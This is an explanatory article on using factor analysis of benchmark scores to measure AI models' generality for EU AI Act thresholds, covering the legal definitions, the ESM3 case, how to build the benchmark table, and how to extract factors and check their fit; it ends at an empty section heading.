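# Measuring AI generality as a latent factor for use in legal thresholds

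## What the law means by a general AI model, and what a latent factor is

An AI model is general to the extent that it performs many kinds of task competently. Most software does one job, and a legislature can regulate it according to that job. A large language model drafts contracts, writes computer code and answers chemistry questions, so no single job identifies it, and some legislatures have begun to regulate the model itself. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bases a developer's duties on how general its model is and how the model compares with the most capable ones, but it contains no procedure for measuring either.

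Psychologists faced a similar problem more than a century ago, when they tried to measure general human ability rather than skill at Latin or arithmetic. Their method, factor analysis, uses the correlations among many test scores to infer a quantity that can't be observed directly, called a latent factor. The same method works on the scores of AI models, so it could fill the gap in the law.

A developer who misclassifies a model can now be penalised. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the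 AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Two questions in the AI Act

A provider must first determine whether its model is a "general-purpose AI model". Point 63 of the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. If a model meets the definition, its provider must write documentation for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

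Only models that meet this definition can be classed as carrying "systemic risk". The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* gives two routes to that status. The first is for models with "high-impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. The second is for models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In deciding this, the Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size and quality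 of the training data, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against intrusion.

Article 51 thus mentions benchmarks, but it names none, and it sets no score and no rule for combining scores.

### The proxies that stand in for a definition

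The Act does not define "significant generality". The recitals, the numbered statements of purpose that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, help very little. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 97*, the definition should be based on "key functional characteristics", in particular generality and the competent performance of many distinct tasks, which are the terms that need explaining. Recital 98 is more concrete. Under it, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of the data). Parameter count may be only one indicator among others.

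In July 2025, the European Commission switched from counting parameters to measuring training computation. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* set out an "indicative criterion" that a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought a precise list of capabilities and tasks was infeasible, and it wanted a criterion that small developers could check easily. It included text and speech because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It conceded that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

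The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10²², as the law firm Freshfields noted. The Commission raised it to 10²³ after discarding several reference examples below that level, on the ground that academic groups and non-profits had trained those models for research and that they did not represent what the Act should cover. That is a sensible reason to move a regulatory threshold, but it concerns who trained the models and why, not how many tasks they could do.

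The two proxies can also give different results, although the Commission presents its compute figure of 10²³ FLOP as roughly what a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data would need. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens. The same model trained on two trillion tokens, still a great deal of text, would arguably satisfy Recital 98 but use only about an eighth of the Commission's compute figure.

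The guidelines also allow exceptions to the indicative criterion, based on whether a model has significant generality. A model can therefore pass the criterion without being general-purpose, or fail it and still be general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model that transcribes speech, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. It meets the criterion because it uses enough compute and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The Commission treats a model that generates songs from lyrics the same way. These cases are clear, but in a disputed case the provider must still interpret "significant generality", for which the Commission has set neither a number of tasks nor a standard of performance. In a footnote, it leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks for this purpose in future.

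The Act itself provides the proxy for the second question. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes. That paper surveys twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and finds that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators use compute and size because both are easy to define and measure, even though both are often poor proxies for harm.

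The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed dozens of provisions of the AI Act in July 2026 but left the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65), Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. The presumption at 10²⁵ therefore remained in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

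These texts differ in how hard they are to change, which matters to anyone proposing a better measure. The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own. It can also amend the 10²⁵ figure or supplement the benchmarks and indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Changing the definition of a general-purpose model requires new legislation.

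### ESM3, a model that could fall on either side

The protein model ESM3 illustrates the problem caused by the missing definition. It is a family of three models, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, that handle a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function together. A user supplies some of this information and ESM3 fills in the rest, which lets biologists design proteins that do not occur in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines its legal status in detail.

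There is a reasonable argument that ESM3 is general-purpose. Other software can build on it, and even the small version, with 1.4 billion parameters, exceeds the figure in Recital 98. With little retraining, it can also generate new sequences, predict structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, annotate function and refine designs step by step, which biologists regard as different tasks.

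On the other hand, Recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs of a general-purpose model, and the Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language or text-prompted pictures. Protein sequences are neither, unless "language" is read very broadly. The Commission also lists models of "physical systems" as examples of narrow models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude, with regret, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

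Compute supports their case less clearly than they suggest. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, ten times the Commission's figure. But by the rule of thumb above, 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report come to only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the published number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter model. If so, the smallest version meets the parameter proxy but not the compute proxy.

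The disagreement is over whether five tasks within protein biology are "a wide range of distinct tasks" or five variations on one task, and more computation would not resolve it. Someone has to decide which tasks count as distinct before anyone can measure the breadth of a model's competence, and the Act provides no criteria for deciding.

### From test scores to a latent factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models. It might consist of a thousand exam questions, with the percentage of correct answers as the score. Suppose four models have taken three benchmarks, with these invented results:

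| Model | Coding | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 85 |

Models in the table that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to +1. It is +1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. For these scores, the correlation is 0.96 between coding and law, 0.99 between coding and chemistry, and 0.95 between law and chemistry. Every pair of tests correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

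The content of the tests does not require this pattern. Knowing contract law does not help a model balance a chemical equation. One possible explanation is that each score depends partly on a single hidden quantity, large in model D and small in model A, and partly on something specific to the benchmark. The hidden quantity is the latent factor. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether better coding scores still go with better law scores among models with the same amount of the hidden quantity. If they do, one factor is not enough to explain the scores. A latent factor is called a general factor if all or nearly all the tests depend on it in the same direction.

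The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this reasoning in 1904, in an article titled *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared schoolchildren's standing in subjects such as classics, French, English and mathematics with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. All the correlations were positive, even between pitch and classics. A subject that correlated strongly with one other measure also tended to correlate strongly with the rest, and in a table of the correlations, the values shrank in roughly the same proportion from one column to the next. A single common factor would produce this pattern if each test depended on it to a different degree. Spearman took the pattern as evidence that such a factor existed and called it general intelligence. He inferred the factor from the correlations rather than testing for it directly, and psychologists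 have argued ever since about what, if anything, it corresponds to in the mind.

### Level, breadth and danger

The word "general" means different things in "general factor" and "general-purpose model". A general factor is general because it relates to all the *tests* in a set. A model's position on that factor shows how well it does overall. This is separate from the model's breadth, which is how evenly its competence extends over different kinds of task.

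A fifth model, E, scores 95 in coding, 50 in law and 50 in chemistry. Its average is 65, the same as model C's, so the average alone does not show that C is about equally good at all three subjects while E is much better at coding than at the other two. Models A and C are equally even, each with a gap of ten points between its best and worst subject, but A is poor at all three. Evenness alone is therefore not what the Act requires either, because a general-purpose model has to perform its many tasks *competently*.

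The EU's first question is about breadth and a minimum of competence, and the second is about the level of capability compared with the best models of the day. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, kept the two questions separate when it commissioned expert studies for the Act, with one framework for categorising general-purpose models and a different proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. A single score from factor analysis appears to be an answer to the second question, and using it for the first would need a further argument.

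The systemic-risk rules are meant to address danger, the third quantity. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so the legislators expected danger to follow from level. It often may, but the European Commission acknowledges in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example because very many people use them or because developers have built them into more powerful systems.

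ESM3 is a different kind of exception, because its possible danger comes from depth in one field. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call these judgements subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk. Still, if the judgements are even partly right, a better measure of breadth would not help, since it might only confirm that ESM3 is too narrow for the Act. They propose, among other remedies, amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is not general-purpose.

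## Building the table of models and benchmark scores

Factor analysis and related methods start from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The invented table of models A to D had twelve cells, all filled, but real tables can have tens of thousands, most of them empty. Whoever builds the table has to choose the models and tests and decide how to run the tests. These choices can raise or lower the correlations before any factor analysis begins.

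A column can hold each model's percentage score on a whole benchmark or its result on a single question. Results on single questions carry more information, because two models with the same percentage may have failed different questions. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang and Wang in which language models with identical accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. It also collects results at this level of detail for 11,891 tasks. But many leaderboards publish only percentages, so tables that cover many benchmarks mostly rely on those.

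### Models that are not independent cases

The usual calculations treat every row as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong for AI models. Anyone can download a model whose developer has released its parameters, train it a little further (fine-tuning), blend it with a related model (merging) or store its parameters less precisely to save memory (quantisation), then enter the result on a leaderboard under a new name. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of such models, and warn that many descend from a few base models. Counting these related models as independent makes the estimates look more precise than they are and pulls the factor towards the peculiarities of the largest families.

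One remedy is to keep a single row for each base model. Hardy and colleagues instead keep all the rows and add terms for each entry's contributor, architecture and size.

Neither remedy makes the rows fully independent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, kept one setting per model in their table of public scores, because the same model at high and low reasoning effort would otherwise fill two nearly identical rows. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba made 54 of the 84 models, and one company's successive models usually have a lot in common. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that rival companies also train on overlapping text from the internet. Error margins based on the number of rows are therefore probably too narrow.

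### Old and new models in one table

Suppose a table has scores on two tests for two equally sized groups of models, one old and one new. Within each group, scores on the two tests are uncorrelated, and the scores on each test have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 5 points. The new group's average is 20 points higher on both tests.

The correlation across the whole table is the covariance of the two tests (how much they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both tests have the same spread here, so that product is simply the variance of either one. Each group's average lies 10 points from the overall average, which contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. The spread within the groups contributes 5² = 25. Only the gap between the groups contributes to the covariance, and it contributes 10 × 10 = 100. The correlation is therefore

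100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8.

It would be 0.5 with a gap of 10 points and 0.94 with a gap of 40. In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies.

The pooled figure is useful for someone choosing between an old model and a new one. But among the new models alone, a high score on one test does not predict the score on the other. This matters for the AI Act because its legal standard for "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, and a 2019 model would not realistically qualify.

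Real tables have this problem. Krakauer's table covers models from February 2019 to December 2025, and Krakauer acknowledges that the early ones are bad at everything and the late ones good at everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives an example from its data. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough for the order to differ from test to test.

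It would be sensible to calculate the correlations within shorter periods, perhaps a year each, as well as for the whole table, although each period will contain few models. The adviser should choose models by release date, not by score. If the adviser picks only models whose two scores total at least 150, any model that is weak on one test must be strong on the other, which lowers the correlation and can even make it negative.

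### Benchmarks and the tasks they leave out

A table that contains only mathematics and coding benchmarks can't show how broad a model's abilities are. Two models could each score 80 on ten such benchmarks, even if one would score 75 on law, medicine and translation and the other would score 20. Their rows in the table would be identical, so any statistical method would give them the same result.

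A model's mathematics score often predicts its other scores well. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. But these correlations describe the models already in the table. A model built only for mathematics and code would not fit the pattern, and a test of "significant generality" has to identify such a model.

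Krsteski and colleagues describe Epoch AI's data as mainly coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 entries, among them tests of writing, chess and operating a computer desktop, so the description is less accurate than it was. The mix of benchmarks still affects how the top models rank. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software tests alone. Adding enough software benchmarks could reverse the overall order without any change in either model.

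The task domains therefore have to be chosen before the benchmarks, based on a judgement about which tasks matter for the law. Each domain also needs more than one benchmark, because with only one, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a model's weakness in the domain or a quirk of the test.

Repeated columns are a less obvious problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried to keep one column per benchmark family, yet their table has separate columns for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. This gives extra weight to mathematics. The table also has a column for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines other benchmarks and so is almost bound to correlate with them.

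The tests must also be of suitable difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Krakauer measures this by the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. As the standard deviation approaches zero, there is too little variation left to correlate with other scores. A test that every model fails is just as useless. Since an easy test separates only weak models and a hard one only strong models, a table that covers several years needs both. Epoch AI added a set of older benchmarks partly to widen the range of difficulty.

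Raw percentages also need adjustment. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so Epoch AI rescales such scores to make guessing worth zero, and 62.5% becomes 50%. It also corrects for faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers had errors, so Epoch AI counts 57% there as a perfect score. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting the index, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the index depends on how this is done.

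### Empty cells

Krakauer's table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells contain a score. MMLU, an older exam in 57 subjects, has scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of repairing software, has scores for 21%. The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos first collected had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells were filled.

How much missing scores harm an estimate depends on why they are missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates three patterns. Some gaps are random, such as those caused by a dropped connection, and make an estimate less precise without biasing it. Others depend on the model and the question, and a method can allow for them if the table records the relevant facts. The most harmful gaps depend on the missing result itself. In the simulation, all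 the wrong answers to certain questions are removed, so every remaining answer to those questions is correct.

Benchmark tables have two harmful kinds of gaps. Researchers rarely run old models on new tests, so some gaps follow release dates. Developers may also leave out results that make a model look bad, and readers can't detect those omissions from release dates. Averaging the available scores would be a mistake because it would rank an old model with 85% on easy tests above a new one with 45% on hard tests.

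The simplest approach is to drop every model that lacks a score. This leaves Krakauer with 19 models on five benchmarks. The lowest-scoring of them dates from July 2023, although the full table goes back to 2019. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, but only six with scores on the same thirteen, far too few for a factor analysis of thirteen benchmarks. A less strict approach calculates each correlation from all the models that have scores on both benchmarks. Krakauer and Epoch AI both do this for some of their analyses, requiring at least five shared models. With only five, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Because each correlation comes from a different set of models, the correlations taken together may also be impossible for any single group of models.

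Researchers can also estimate the missing scores, which statisticians call imputation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos narrowed their table to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their method, BenchPress, finds a few underlying patterns in the known scores and uses them to fill the gaps. To test it, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a separate test, they predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release and some of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one of those scores and 2.6 with ten.

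That is accurate enough for deciding which tests to run next, but it is weaker support for a legal finding. BenchPress assumes that a few patterns explain the scores, and more than three-quarters of the entries in the completed table are estimates, so a factor analysis of that table will tend to find a few patterns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos guard against this by also checking the observed scores alone, and anyone who imputes should do the same. Researchers can also test predictions only against measured scores because, as *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes, naturally missing entries offer no true value to compare with. Imputation is likely to do worst on an unusual specialist, because it replaces that model's unmeasured weaknesses with what is normal for other models.

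A third approach leaves the cells empty and fits a statistical model to the scores that exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the framework behind Epoch AI's index, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Suppose model P has a score only on test 1, model Q only on test 2, and model R on both. R's scores show how much harder test 2 is, which makes P and Q comparable. The comparison fails if R is unusually good at one of the tests, so a sound table needs many models scored on more than one test. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of selective reporting.

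This third approach is the best of the three for combining old public data, since it neither discards most of the table nor treats guesses as measurements. A regulator, though, can have the missing tests run. Krsteski and colleagues spent about $10,000 running five models on six benchmarks, or roughly $330 per combination. At around that price, a regulator can afford to fill every cell for a few dozen recent models, at least for those still available to run.

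### One setting for all models, or each model's best

Even a table with no missing scores may mix results that are not comparable. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average score of 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, token limits and other settings used to draw out a model's performance.

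Models that act as agents need a scaffold, the software that turns their text into actions and returns the results. Krsteski and colleagues treat a model and its scaffold as a single test-taker, because changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, has about sixty checks per task and counts a task as complete only if the work passes all of them. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each check, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than 5% of the tasks.

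An adviser can use the same prompt, tools and token limit for every model. The scores then show how the models compare under those conditions. But they may underrate a model that needs a higher token limit or a different scaffold, and its developer could fairly object that the low score reflects the settings rather than the model's ability.

The alternative is to use each model's best result. For each benchmark in its index, Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning, combining only versions with the same name and release date. This measures the upper end of what a model can do, which suits a law concerned with dangerous capabilities, since a determined user will also look for the best settings.

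Using each model's best result favours the models that people have tested most. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 runs will still be about 3.5 points too high on average, while a single run will have no such bias. If the adviser uses best results, every model should get the same number of attempts and the same budget.

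For high-impact capabilities, it seems right to use each model's best results under an equal budget, provided that the models used for comparison get the same treatment. A fairer test of breadth would let the provider choose one configuration and keep it for every benchmark, because if a model needs different scaffolds for law, chemistry and code, some of the breadth comes from the people who built them.

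## Extracting a general factor from the table

Once the table is finished, the adviser can reduce its columns to one figure per model in five steps: standardise the scores, calculate the correlations between benchmarks, extract components or factors, decide how many to keep, and score each model. Software does the arithmetic, but the adviser has to choose an extraction method and a rule for the number of factors. Published studies of language models have variously found one, three and eight factors, partly because these choices differ.

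### Standardised scores and their correlations

A ten-point lead can be large on one benchmark and trivial on another. To put benchmarks on the same scale, the analyst subtracts each benchmark's average from its scores and divides the result by the benchmark's standard deviation. In the invented table of models A to D, the coding scores average 53.75 with a standard deviation of 21.4, so model D's score of 80 becomes (80 − 53.75) / 21.4 = 1.23. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

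If Z is the table of standardised scores for N models, the correlations are

R = ZᵀZ / (N − 1).

To correlate two benchmarks, the analyst multiplies each model's standardised scores on them, adds up the products and divides by N − 1, where N is the number of models. The matrix R holds these correlations, with one row and one column per benchmark and 1s down the diagonal. Ordinary correlation measures straight-line relations, but scores flatten out as models approach a test's ceiling, so Epoch AI correlates the models' rank orders instead.

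### Principal components

The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Its weights, v, satisfy

R v = e v,

where e is the largest number for which such weights exist. Mathematicians call v an eigenvector and e its eigenvalue. Here e is also the variance of the weighted sum.

Suppose there are four benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.8. Each row of R then contains one 1 and three 0.8s, which sum to 3.4. Because every row has the same sum, a vector of equal weights is an eigenvector of R, with eigenvalue 3.4. The other three eigenvalues are 0.2 each, so the equal weights define the first component. Four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and the first component captures 3.4 / 4 = 85% of it. If every pair correlates at 0.6 instead, the first eigenvalue is 2.8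 and the share is 70%.

If k benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component explains r + (1 − r)/k of the variance, so using few benchmarks makes the general factor look stronger than it is. Four uncorrelated benchmarks still give a first component with 25% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.6, the share is 70% for four benchmarks but 62% for twenty. Krakauer's share of 90% comes from only five benchmarks.

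### The factor model

A principal component summarises the scores without explaining them. Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from:

x = Λη + ε.

Here x is a model's list of standardised scores, η (eta) is the latent factor or factors, Λ (lambda) holds the loadings, and ε (epsilon) is whatever is specific to each benchmark, including random measurement error. If the specific parts are unrelated to the factors and to one another, the correlations must have the form

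R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ (psi) contains only the variances of the specific parts. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is just the product of their loadings.

In the example, each loading is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, because the product of two loadings must equal the correlation of 0.8. The factor accounts for 80% of each benchmark's variance, and the other 20% is specific to that benchmark. The principal component accounted for 85% because it has no ε term and so includes some of the specific variance. The difference grows as the correlations fall. The factor accounts for 60% and the principal component for 70% when the correlations are 0.6, and these shares fall to 0% and 25% when the correlations are zero.

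Subtracting the factor leaves no correlation between the four benchmarks, as it should. Subtracting the first principal component leaves every pair correlated at −1/3, although nothing in the example makes strength on one benchmark go with weakness on another. Krakauer subtracted the first component from five benchmarks and found mostly negative correlations, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, these correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative, although the figures come from only 19 models. MATH and GPQA Diamond (difficult mathematics and science) correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval (school arithmetic and short programs) at 0.53.

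Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly objects that principal components ignore measurement error, so the "capabilities" they produce fit the observed benchmarks too closely. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared factor analysis with principal components on 60 models and 44 tasks. The strongest factor and the strongest component were similar, but the weaker ones often were not. The average of the factor scores correlated at 0.73 with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, while the average of the component scores correlated at 0.28. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues take this as support for factor analysis, but the comparison with human preferences covers just 13 models, and a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about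 0.86.

The choice of method may not change the ranking on a single overall number much, but it can greatly change the reported percentage of variance explained. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports that one principal component explains 75% of the variance across eight Danish-language tests, and that one factor explains 95%. A single factor cannot explain more of the total variance than the first principal component does, so the 95% is presumably a share of the variance the tests have in common. A legal document that cites "variance explained" should specify whether it means total or shared variance.

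### How many factors to keep

Kaiser's rule, the oldest common one, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component captures more variance than a single benchmark does. But chance correlations in a small table can push an eigenvalue above 1. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for a group of four models on four benchmarks, but acknowledges that four models cannot confirm a second factor. The software's scaling also seems to have inflated the figure. The eigenvalues should add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64% of that, so the second is probably nearer 1.4.

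Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, allows for chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps the real table's j-th factor only if

eⱼ > the 95th percentile of eⱼ in the random tables.

*AGC-Bench* (2026), for example, studied creativity in 83 models across six domains. The first eigenvalue was 4.89, or 81.5% of the total of 6, compared with a 95th percentile of 1.53 in 1,000 random tables.

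Parallel analysis can miss a second factor when the first is very large. Suppose twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.73. The first eigenvalue is then at least 9, so the other eleven eigenvalues add up to at most 3. A real second factor could have an eigenvalue below the threshold set by random data, which is a little above 1.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used another rule to choose the number of factors, the Hull method, which balances a model's fit against its complexity. They analysed 29 language models, from the original GPT-3 family to early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method indicated three factors, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning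 and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

### Checking whether the factors reproduce the correlations

Confirmatory factor analysis is a stricter check than Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis, which use only eigenvalues. The analyst specifies in advance which benchmarks load on which factors, estimates the loadings, and compares the correlations they imply with the observed ones. The possible models range from one in which each benchmark has its own unrelated factor to one in which a single factor explains all the correlations. Hardy and colleagues write both of these as equations, then compare them with intermediate models.

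Four indices summarise the comparison. In the table below, k is the number of benchmarks, N the number of models, r an observed correlation and r̂ the implied one. The statistic χ² (chi-squared) increases as the fit worsens, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of estimated parameters. A subscript 0 marks a baseline in which no benchmarks correlate. The last column gives the usual limits, which Ilić and Gignac (2024) apply in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

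| Index | Formula | Meaning | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRMR | √[Σ(r − r̂)² / (k(k + 1)/2)] | Typical gap between observed and implied correlations | 0.08 or less |
| RMSEA | √[(χ² − df) / (df(N − 1))] | Misfit per degree of freedom | 0.08 or less |
| CFI | 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀) | Share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes | 0.95 or more |
| TLI | (χ²₀/df₀ − χ²/df) / (χ²₀/df₀ − 1) | Similar to CFI, with a penalty for extra parameters | 0.95 or more |

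Burnell and colleagues' three-factor solution fits poorly by these standards, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26. The researchers attribute the poor fit to their small sample, which is reasonable since they tested barely more models than tasks. A Bayesian analysis, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it is not independent confirmation.

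Ilić and Gignac had far more AI models. They took 3,862 entries from the Hugging Face leaderboard in March 2024, removed near-duplicates and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. They expected four group abilities beneath a general one, but a model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (TLI 0.814) and a two-factor model was not much better (0.870).

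They turned to a bifactor model, in which a test can depend on the general factor and on a narrower group factor at the same time:

xⱼ = λⱼg + γⱼs + εⱼ.

Here g is the general factor, s is a group factor uncorrelated with g, and λⱼ and γⱼ are test j's loadings on g and s. All 12 tests loaded on g, and the knowledge and reading tests also loaded on s. This model fit much better, with a CFI of 0.984, a TLI of 0.977 and an SRMR of 0.025. The RMSEA was √[(250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590)] = 0.089, slightly over the limit, but Ilić and Gignac accepted it because the SRMR was so low.

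That result deserves some caution. The researchers reached the bifactor model only after the others had failed, and they allowed extra correlation within three pairs of tests, in one case because the software's diagnostics suggested it. Models adjusted this way tend to fit the original data better than new data. Two larger samples gave similar results, but they came from the same leaderboard and overlapped with the first sample.

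The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, which is the sum of the squared general loadings, 7.87, divided by 12. Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This measures how much of the variation in a *total* score comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (Σλⱼ)² / Var(Σxⱼ).

The value is higher than 65.6% because, when the test scores are added, their general parts accumulate while their specific parts partly cancel out. For an equally weighted total, the tests' average loading of 0.81 and average correlation of 0.73 give (12 × 0.81)² / (12 + 132 × 0.73) = 0.87, so the published 0.94 may depend on how the total was formed. Either figure is high enough to treat the total as mainly a measure of the general factor.

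### Giving each model a score

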